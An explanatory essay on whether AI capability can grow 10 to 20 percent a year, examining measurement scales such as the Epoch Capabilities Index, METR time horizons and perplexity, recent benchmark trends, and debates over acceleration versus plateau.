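# Can AI capability keep growing 10 to 20 percent a year, and what would that rate mean for work and risk?

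## What does it mean for AI capability to grow 10 to 20 percent a year?

AI capability is what an artificial intelligence system can do, such as translate a contract or find a bug in a program. If capability grows 10 percent a year, some measure of it is 1.1 times its original value after one year and 1.21 times after two. At 20 percent, the multipliers are 1.2 and 1.44. Either rate would be very fast for a national economy but slow for AI, where the computing power used has recently at least tripled each year. A moderate rate would still change a great deal if it compounded for many years, and how much depends on what is growing.

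### The basic terms

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, which produce text, computer code or commands to other software by predicting what comes next. A model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by *training* the model, which means running it on a very large number of examples and making small adjustments to the parameters along the way to improve its output. Running the finished model to get answers is called *inference*.

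A model's capability is separate from how many people use it and what they pay for it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave an example in a February 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, is equally capable at any company, and any developer can set it up easily. But startups adopt it many months before a large food seller does, because the food seller must first put it through legal review, security checks and compliance.

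A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-2 was one in 2019. In November 2026, the most capable were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI ranks models with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score estimated from each model's results on many *benchmarks*, or fixed sets of test tasks.

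A law needs a more precise threshold than "most capable". According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's draft rules of June 2026 would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wants to eventually replace the operation count with a capability test, because it expects dangerous models to need less and less computation.

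Those operations are *compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. TIME reports that the Perceptron Mark I, a 1957 device that learned to tell whether a card had its mark on the left or the right, took about 700,000 operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, some 700 billion billion times as many.

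Running a model also takes compute, a little for a short answer and far more when the model works through a long problem step by step. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned, forecasts that running a model over its lifetime will take about as much compute as training it did. Experiments take compute too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides the largest developers' compute among research, training and inference.

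*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. It rises when researchers find better training methods or assemble better data, and models then reach the same capabilities with less computation, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* has it. A small system called nanochat now matches GPT-2 at one six-hundredth of the training cost, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. (That is a price and not a count of operations, so cheaper chips may account for part of the saving.)

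*Effective compute* is the compute a developer uses multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Epoch AI defines it as the physical compute that the same performance would have required if algorithms had not improved. If a developer trains a new model with four times the compute of its last one, using methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result, effective compute grows twelvefold. Smaller rates also multiply, so 20 percent more compute and a 20 percent gain in efficiency make 44 percent more effective compute.

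### The arithmetic of compounding

Growth compounds when a quantity increases each year by a fixed share of its current value, so each increase is larger than the last. A quantity that grows at an annual rate g reaches (1 + g)^t times its starting value after t years and doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth each year | Doubling time | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
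| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 6.7 times |
| 20 percent | 3.8 years | 2.5 times | 6.2 times | 38 times |
| 200 percent (tripling) | 7.6 months | 243 times | 59,049 times | 3.5 billion times |

The bottom row has a real counterpart, at least for single years. Counted in units of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, Epoch AI estimates. Ten triplings in a row are another matter, if only because somebody has to pay for the chips. (Tripling is growth of 200 percent, since the increase is twice the starting amount. Amodei calls it 300 percent in the interview, which is an easy slip.)

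Two quantities that start equal and grow at 10 and 20 percent a year stay close for the first few years, but after twenty years the faster one is almost six times as large. Both rates are far slower than the growth of AI's inputs. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI projects that the largest models of 2030 will take 1,000 times the training compute of the largest in 2025. Quadrupling every year produces that increase in five years. The same increase would take 38 years at 20 percent a year and 72 years at 10 percent.

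### Where the figure comes from

The range of 10 to 20 percent appears in forecasts of economic growth. Amodei told Patel that AI may bring "10-20% per year growth in the economy" while explaining why compute cannot triple every year forever. He expected AI capability to grow much faster. He gave roughly even odds of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and 90 percent odds within ten. By this he means many copies of an AI whose intellectual abilities match or exceed a Nobel Prize winner's.

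Amodei also told Patel that he had already given the figure in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Its passage on growth is narrower and describes a "dream scenario" of 20 percent annual growth in the developing world, half from AI-assisted economic policy and half from the natural spread of AI-accelerated technologies. Amodei's precedent was the East Asian economies that sustained growth of about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century. He estimated that 20 percent growth would raise sub-Saharan Africa's output per head from about $2,000 to China's level in five to ten years. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, and only the ten-year figure is close to China's level at the time of the essay. Population growth would make output per head lower still.

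Other well-known double-digit forecasts are also about output. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists several: Amodei forecasts 10 to 15 percent a year, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts 30 percent or more in his essay "Situational Awareness", and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, forecasts an economy that doubles every year. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) used "explosive" only for growth in world output above 30 percent a year, so Amodei's range is too low to count.

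Nobody prominent seems to have forecast that AI capability itself will grow 10 to 20 percent a year. The closest thing is a scenario in a course text for business readers, *Tracking AI Progress and Trends*, in which capability improves by 5 to 10 percent a year, much as cars' fuel efficiency rose over half a century. *Tracking AI Progress and Trends* rejects that scenario, citing measurements by METR, a research organisation, which found that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. The text gives no unit for the 5 to 10 percent. It also calls the scenario "slow linear growth", which is inaccurate because a steady percentage compounds, whereas linear growth adds the same amount every year.

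People at the leading laboratories describe capability in other terms. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that scaling laws (fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its compute, data or size) predict an exponential increase in cognitive capabilities as computing power grows, but he gave no yearly rate. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits to capability, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He did not specify where the first limit should lie, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026). A week later Amodei proposed capability thresholds, also without values, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Epoch AI does publish a rate, but in points rather than percentages. The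 best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and converting that to a percentage requires a scale on which percentages are meaningful.

### Inputs, capability and effects

A growth figure for AI may describe its inputs (compute, data, algorithms), its capability, or its effects, such as output, jobs and harm. In 2025, the world's AI compute tripled, the best ECI score was rising by 14 points a year, and Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion to between $9 billion and $10 billion. Any of these could be called "the growth of AI", but none can be used in place of another.

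More compute generally increases capability, with diminishing returns. Amodei told Patel that the relation is log-linear. A model's score on mathematics contests, for instance, rises by a constant amount each time its developers multiply the training by a constant factor. Suppose that tripling the compute adds 10 points. The next 10 points then require nine times the original compute, and the 10 after that require 27 times. A laboratory that triples its compute every year therefore gains 10 points a year. Amodei used the same relation to explain why a company would not spend every spare dollar on training. Raising training's share of the compute from 50 to 70 percent multiplies training compute by 1.4. On a log-linear curve, that gives about three-tenths of the gain from a tripling, or 3 points in this example.

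This is hard to reconcile with his "exponential increase" in capabilities unless the two descriptions refer to different scales. Linear growth in test scores could, for example, correspond to exponential growth in the length of the tasks a model can finish. Capability also depends on more than compute. Better algorithms can raise it on the same chips, and a company that uses its new chips to serve customers may end up with no better a model than before.

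The link between capability and its effects is looser. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, including the two at the top of its index. Amodei says his prediction that AI would write 90 percent of the lines of code came true at Anthropic. He calls this a very weak criterion, a long way from AI doing 90 percent of a software engineer's tasks, and further still from a 90 percent fall in demand for engineers. In February 2026 he guessed that coding models sped up the work by 15 to 20 percent overall, compared with perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. These figures compare work with AI to work without it at a given time, and are not rates of growth. In the same interview, Patel cited a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but were in fact about 20 percent less productive.

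Some effects lag for reasons that have little to do with the technology. Amodei's extreme example is polio, which persists in remote places decades after the vaccine arrived. Effects can also come suddenly. Amodei thinks businesses are waiting for AI that operates a computer screen to become reliable enough, even though scores on one benchmark of that skill rose from around 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in a little over a year. If he is right, a small further gain could lead many businesses to start using it at once. Harm also depends on more than capability. A model that can find a security hole does damage only when somebody uses it against a system whose owner has not closed the hole.

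The question of whether AI capability can keep growing 10 to 20 percent a year divides into several others. On what scale would a percentage be meaningful, and how fast has capability risen on existing scales? How long can compute and algorithmic efficiency keep growing, and how much would they have to grow to raise capability 10 to 20 percent a year? Could AI that does AI research make capability grow faster than that? If the rate did hold, how would it affect tasks, jobs, wages and output, and how would it change the threats from misuse and from AI systems themselves? Could anyone choose such a pace?

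## Percent of what? Can capability be measured on a scale where a percentage makes sense?

A percentage makes sense only on a scale with a true zero. Some measures of AI have one, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, but they measure something narrower than general capability. The ECI, which comes closest to a measure of general capability, has no true zero.

Temperature can be measured on three kinds of scale. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order, such as cold, warm and hot. An *interval* scale also has equal steps. Celsius is one, since the increase from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as from 20 to 30. A *ratio* scale adds a zero that means none of the quantity. Kelvin is one, since its zero is the lowest temperature possible.

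When a room warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the number doubles. In Fahrenheit the same change is from 50 to 68, a rise of 36 percent, and in kelvin it is from 283 to 293, a rise of 3.5 percent. Only the kelvin percentage matches a physical change in the room, where air at constant pressure, for instance, expands by 3.5 percent. The Celsius and Fahrenheit percentages depend on the arbitrary zero points of their scales.

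Percentage growth is the increase divided by the starting value. Changing the unit, such as from metres to feet, multiplies every reading by the same constant, which cancels in the division, so the percentage stays the same. Moving the scale's zero adds the same constant to every reading. This changes the starting value but not the increase, so the percentage changes.

### Benchmark scores

The simplest measure of a model is the share of a benchmark's questions that it answers correctly. This score has a true zero, so a model that goes from 40 to 44 correct answers out of 100 has improved its score by 10 percent, but it's much less clear that the model is 10 percent better at anything. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares two people who get 6 and 4 out of 10 on a mathematics test. The first is probably better at mathematics,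 but nobody would say 50 percent better.

One reason is that a score depends on which questions the test's designers chose. Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that gains 20 percentage points has solved 60 more of them. It may have become better at mathematics in general, or learned one trick that 60 similar problems needed. It can even be unclear which of two systems is better. Vaintrob describes one that solves about 40 percent of the regular problems and 20 percent of an extra-hard set, and another that solves 60 percent and 5 percent.

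A single improvement can also be expressed as very different percentages. If a model goes from 90 to 99 correct answers out of 100, its correct answers rise by 10 percent and its errors fall by 90 percent. For an autopilot, the errors matter more. Lewis notes that even a low success rate could be transformative for a system that searches for scientific breakthroughs.

Benchmarks also have floors and ceilings. OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. A score of 50 percent that grows 10 percent a year reaches 100 percent in a little over seven years and can't grow further, so no single benchmark can track growth for decades.

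### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To follow models over a longer period, researchers need to combine easy tests with hard ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the ECI, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method relies on models that have taken more than one test. Suppose an old model and a middling one have both taken an easy test, and the middling model and a new one have both taken a hard test. The middling model links the two tests, so the old and new models can go on one scale even if they have no test in common.

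The link is a formula from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50 percent. The expected score approaches 100 percent when C is far above D and zero when C is far below it. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the observed scores at once, so nobody has to set a benchmark's difficulty by hand.

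Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

Capability and difficulty enter the formula only as a difference, so adding 1,000 to every C and every D leaves every predicted score unchanged. Doubling every C and D while halving every slope also changes nothing. The data therefore cannot determine the scale's zero or its unit, and Epoch AI chose both for convenience by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves".

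In November 2025, Epoch AI's trend line for the best models stood at 154 on its index. A gain of 15.5 points in a year would be growth of 10 percent. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, neither the models nor the gaps between them would change, but the same gain would take the index from 54 to 69.5, which is growth of 29 percent. If it added 100 instead, growth would be 6 percent. Subtracting 100 would also put LLaMA-13B, one of Meta's early models, slightly below zero, and percentage growth is meaningless when the starting number is negative.

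Epoch AI's researchers have published the index with two different zeros. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On that scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and the best models were gaining 0.55 a year, which is 21 percent of GPT-5's score. On the present scale, GPT-5 scores 150 and the best models gain about 14 points a year, or 9 percent. The index can therefore support a growth rate of roughly 10 or 20 percent a year, depending on which version is used.

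A steady gain in points also looks like a slowdown when expressed as a percentage. Fourteen points is 9.1 percent of 154 but 8.1 percent of 173, the best score listed on Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page.

The formula does contain one quantity with a true zero, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Each extra point of capability multiplies this ratio by a fixed factor that depends on the benchmark's slope. Using the rounded slopes, a gain of 14 points multiplies it by about 3 on WeirdML and about 19 on ARC-AGI. Each benchmark therefore has its own growth rate. A single rate would apply to all of them only if their slopes were equal, much as a 100-point lead in chess ratings means the same odds of winning against any opponent.

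### METR's time horizon

METR measures models in units of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a program for testing stock trades by a factor of 30 takes about eight hours.

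They set the lengths mainly by timing skilled professionals, who made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, though 21 tasks have only an estimated length. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a pass or a fail. METR has since enlarged the collection to about 230 tasks, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

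For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the task's length t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit finds two unknowns, h and β. When t equals h, t/h is 1, and so is any power of it, so the chance of success is exactly one half. This makes h the model's 50 percent time horizon. The other unknown, β, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a β close to 1. Its odds of success therefore roughly halved each time task length doubled.

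This formula is nearly the same as the ECI's. The main difference is that it measures each task's difficulty by how long the task takes people, so the scale has a true zero. A two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task, whatever unit of time is used.

The choice of people to time affects the length of the horizons more than their growth rate. On a few real jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If METR had timed faster workers, and they had been faster by the same factor on every task, all the horizons would be shorter but would grow at the same rate. Because the factor varies between tasks, the growth rate would be only approximately the same.

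So a growth rate of 10 to 20 percent a year has a definite meaning here. If the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, the horizon would reach a working month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours, in ln(167/16) / ln(1 + g) years, where g is the annual growth rate.

| Growth in time horizon | Horizon after one year | Time from 16 hours to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent a year | 17.6 hours | 25 years |
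| 20 percent a year | 19.2 hours | 13 years |
| Doubling every 7 months | 52 hours | 2 years |

The last row uses the rate that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, which is one doubling every seven months. Going from 16 to 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings, or about 24 months.

Even with a true zero, the growth rate depends on how the horizon is defined. METR uses the task length at which a model succeeds 50 percent of the time. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead uses the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than the people METR timed, who also fail more often on longer tasks. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. At those rates, the horizon grows 80-fold in a year under the paper's definition and 3.4-fold under METR's.

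The available tasks also limit how far anyone can measure. The longest tasks in the original collection took people around 30 hours, far short of a working month. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that the newer collection has relatively few tasks that the latest models fail.

METR (2026) warns that doubling a model's horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if the model needs human help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated, and each will take a person longer to sort out.

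### The same progress on both scales

Ho and colleagues found that a model's score on their index predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. Steady growth in points and exponential growth in task length therefore largely describe the same progress.

The percentage increase in capability depends on the scale used. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has an ECI of 155, which is 3 percent higher than the 150 of its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Its time horizon is 145 percent longer, at 719 minutes compared with 293, according to Lewis.

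Growth of 10 percent a year means very different things on the ECI and time-horizon scales. If 5 ECI points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, 10 percent growth from an ECI of 154 is about three doublings, and after a year models could finish tasks more than eight times as long. That is slightly faster than the recent pace. Growth of 10 percent in the time horizon would be worth only 0.7 ECI points, about a twentieth of the recent pace.

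### Perplexity

To work out a model's perplexity, researchers give it a passage of text. The model reads the passage one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Researchers often work with the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, which is zero for a perfect predictor.

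Suppose a model's perplexity falls from 10 to 9. That's a 10 percent improvement, but the loss falls from 2.30 to 2.20, which is under 5 percent. A perfect score is impossible because no one can fully predict what a person will write next. If the lowest achievable perplexity were 5 (an invented figure), the part of the loss that a better model could still remove would have fallen by 15 percent. All three percentages are correct, but each is measured from a different zero point. The numbers also change with the text and how a developer splits it into tokens, so a comparison between models has to hold both fixed.

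It's harder to say what better prediction is worth. Lewis compares prediction to reaction time in people, which has a ratio scale but correlates only weakly with intelligence, so someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as clever.

### Is any scale a scale of capability?

Lewis concludes that AI capability has no good y-axis, meaning that no existing scale has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. He argues that a test can rank two models as long as its scores go up with ability. To show how much better one model is, the scores must also be proportional to what the test measures, and that must be very nearly what people care about. Running speed meets both conditions for sprinting, so a person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as good as a professional. It doesn't meet the second condition for football, because speed helps a footballer but a player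 who is twice as fast is not twice as good.

One commenter replied that temperature was not simple either. Thermometers that rely on different physical effects can be calibrated to agree at two points and still disagree elsewhere, and a one-degree change is far harder to achieve near absolute zero than at room temperature. Scientists cope by choosing an outcome they need to predict, building a model that predicts it, and constantly checking the model. Lewis largely accepts the comparison and points out that physicists reached a sound temperature scale by refining theory and instruments together. But AI has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water, and a better scale may take a long time to develop.

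Lewis objects that the ECI's equal steps come from the choice of formula. An S-shaped curve and a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent fit the benchmark data about equally well, but they space the models differently. He considers this a fairly minor problem, since the overall picture hardly changes. He sees a larger problem in the method's assumption that every benchmark has the same shape of curve, because without it the data only rank the models. Benchmark designers also keep writing new tests to separate the current models, so the scale changes as the models do. Lewis suspects that this accounts for some of the apparent acceleration in 2024.

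Epoch AI says the ECI scale is linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. If the scale is linear, it is reasonable to make rough comparisons between one year's gain and another's. Linearity does not justify expressing those gains as percentages, and Epoch AI does not claim that it does.

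Lewis has a different objection to the time horizon, since he accepts that it has a real zero and real multiples. He thinks it may grow exponentially because the time a person needs rises steeply as a task gets harder for them. A question that a doctoral student in mathematics can answer quickly might take Lewis weeks with the textbooks, but he would not conclude that the student has hundreds of times his ability. If working time grows exponentially with difficulty, then steady growth in the difficulty of the tasks AI can do will produce exponential growth in the time horizon. He adds that the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger, in minutes, than all the progress from the beginning of AI to Opus 4.5, which he finds absurd as a description of capability.

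The example proves less than it seems to, because any quantity that more than doubles has this property. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so two thirds of the compute at year's end was new, and nobody finds that absurd. The absurdity comes from treating minutes as units of capability, so the example doesn't undermine claims about the length of tasks. Vaintrob shares many of Lewis's doubts about benchmarks but counts time horizons among the measures with natural units (and mentions being friends with one of the researchers behind them).

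Lewis himself raises a further defence, that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be about twice as useful. He answers that task length and usefulness are only loosely linked. While horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's estimates of AI's effect on software engineers' speed ranged from a 20 percent slowdown to a 20 percent speedup.

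He would rather look at economic indicators, which at least measure something people already care about. Money has a true zero, so percentage growth in revenue is meaningful, but it can still be a poor guide to the future. Another commenter observed that if the trend in Anthropic's revenue continued, it would equal the output of the rest of the world economy in about three years.

### What 10 percent would mean on each scale

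| Scale | Does it have a true zero? | Meaning of 10 percent growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Yes, no correct answers | A tenth more correct answers on that test, until the score reaches 100 percent |
| ECI | No | Nothing definite, because the figure depends on Epoch AI's choice of zero |
| Time horizon | Yes, a task of no length | Tasks a tenth longer, at the same success rate |
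| Perplexity | Its lowest value is 1; the loss has a zero | No standard meaning for growth, since lower is better; a 10 percent fall means a tenth fewer equally likely options |
| Effective compute | Yes, no compute | A tenth more input, with an unknown gain in capability |

Of these measures, the time horizon is the best for judging a rate of 10 to 20 percent over many years, because it has no built-in ceiling and its unit means something outside the test. On that scale, the claim is that the software tasks a model can complete get 10 to 20 percent longer each year, which is narrower than saying AI becomes 10 to 20 percent more capable. ECI gains can still be compared between periods, but only in points.

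## How fast has AI capability been growing?

AI capability has been growing much faster than 10 to 20 percent a year on nearly every measure where a percentage growth rate makes sense. For example, the length of the software tasks that the best models can complete is growing about tenfold a year. Sceptics argue that this growth is about to level off, but the evidence from 2026 has gone against them. Their other argument, that much of the growth does not carry over to real work, has better evidence behind it.

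### Points on the ECI

The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15.5 points a year from then until the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the acceleration at 90 percent. The figure of 14 points a year given earlier covers a later period, starting in September 2024. On OpenAI's own version of the index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.

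Some of the acceleration was recovery from a stall. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and thirteen months later the best model on the index, a newer version of GPT-4, had reached only 127.3. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro then scored 154 in November 2025. The pace before 2024 is also much less certain than the pace since, because Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 18 points wide for GPT-4 and 7 points wide for Gemini 3 Pro.

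Public scores leave out models that companies have not released. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept growing at the same pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

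### Task length

When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it remeasured 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as in Kwa and colleagues' original study (and closer to six and a half months than the seven usually quoted). For models released since 2023 it was 131 days, with a range of 107 to 161, and for those released since 2024 it was 89 days. These doubling times correspond to growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year.

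The choice of tasks accounts for part of the change. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent and GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Only 31 tasks in the enlarged set take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, a few odd successes or failures can move its measured horizon by days. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above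 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November and presented evidence from longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information's coverage, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. This fits the earlier measurements fairly well. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, while a seven-month doubling time gives 24 hours.

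Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody has yet measured how fast AI is improving at this kind of work.

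### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1 percent. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models. Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so changing the software around a model can raise its score by about 30 points.

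The rise from 1 to 79 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in eight months is a 79-fold increase, which can't be repeated because only 21 points remain. The ECI formula gives a better sense of its size. If ARC-AGI-3 scores rose as steeply with ECI as scores on the first ARC-AGI did, the increase would take about 28 ECI points, or two years of progress at the recent pace. Either ARC-AGI-3 scores rise more steeply with general capability, or models improved at this kind of puzzle about three times as fast as they did overall.

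### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares how well different curves predict results that were not used to fit them. This guards against a trend that looks steeper only because of a few lucky models or a convenient choice of where the line bends. The paper covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, which tests models on writing machine-learning code for unusual problems.

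The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, and another was a pair of lines, one for *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for all other models. A third was a line that could break wherever that best fitted the data. The other five get steeper over time: a line with a logarithmic bend, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

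To compare the curves, the researchers fitted each one to the data up to some date, such as June 2024 for the ECI, and used it to predict the following six months. Then they added one more observation and repeated the exercise. This penalises a flexible curve that fits the old data closely but forecasts badly. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress, and checked whether leaving out observations changed which curve predicted best.

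Three of the four measures sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Across those three, a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. If this description is right, the pace changed once and has been steady since. But several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it cannot pin down a precise growth rate. The lines and curves give similar results for the past two years but would give very different forecasts over ten.

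WeirdML V2 was the exception, since a single straight line fitted its results best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not been training models for these conditions. The index also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. That makes these subjects well suited to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work without easily checked answers. METR's results on judgment, seven months later, support this.

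### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. An S-curve looks exponential at first, is steepest at its midpoint and then flattens towards a ceiling. They fitted one to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and found a midpoint of 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's date. The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

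That comparison favors the S-curve. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, so a miss of one minute counts the same for GPT-2, with a horizon of a few seconds, as for a model with a horizon of nearly three hours. The few most recent models therefore determine the fit. METR uses logarithms, which give every doubling since 2019 equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curves on the same data they had used to fit them. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative and don't claim to refute METR.

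Their second model has a more interesting idea in it:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" is a model's ability without step-by-step reasoning, "reasoning" is the quality of that reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Base ability and reasoning each follow an S-curve. When one flattens just as the other starts rising quickly, their product can look exponential for years. By this account, base ability passed its midpoint in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its midpoint in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless someone makes another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

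Later models exceeded both versions. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint, so a midpoint in spring or summer 2025, when the best models had horizons of about 95 to 110 minutes on METR's original tasks, implies a ceiling of around three and a half hours. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025 (with a range from under 2 hours to 21), but Ge and colleagues' sample stops just before that model. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached about a working week in the autumn.

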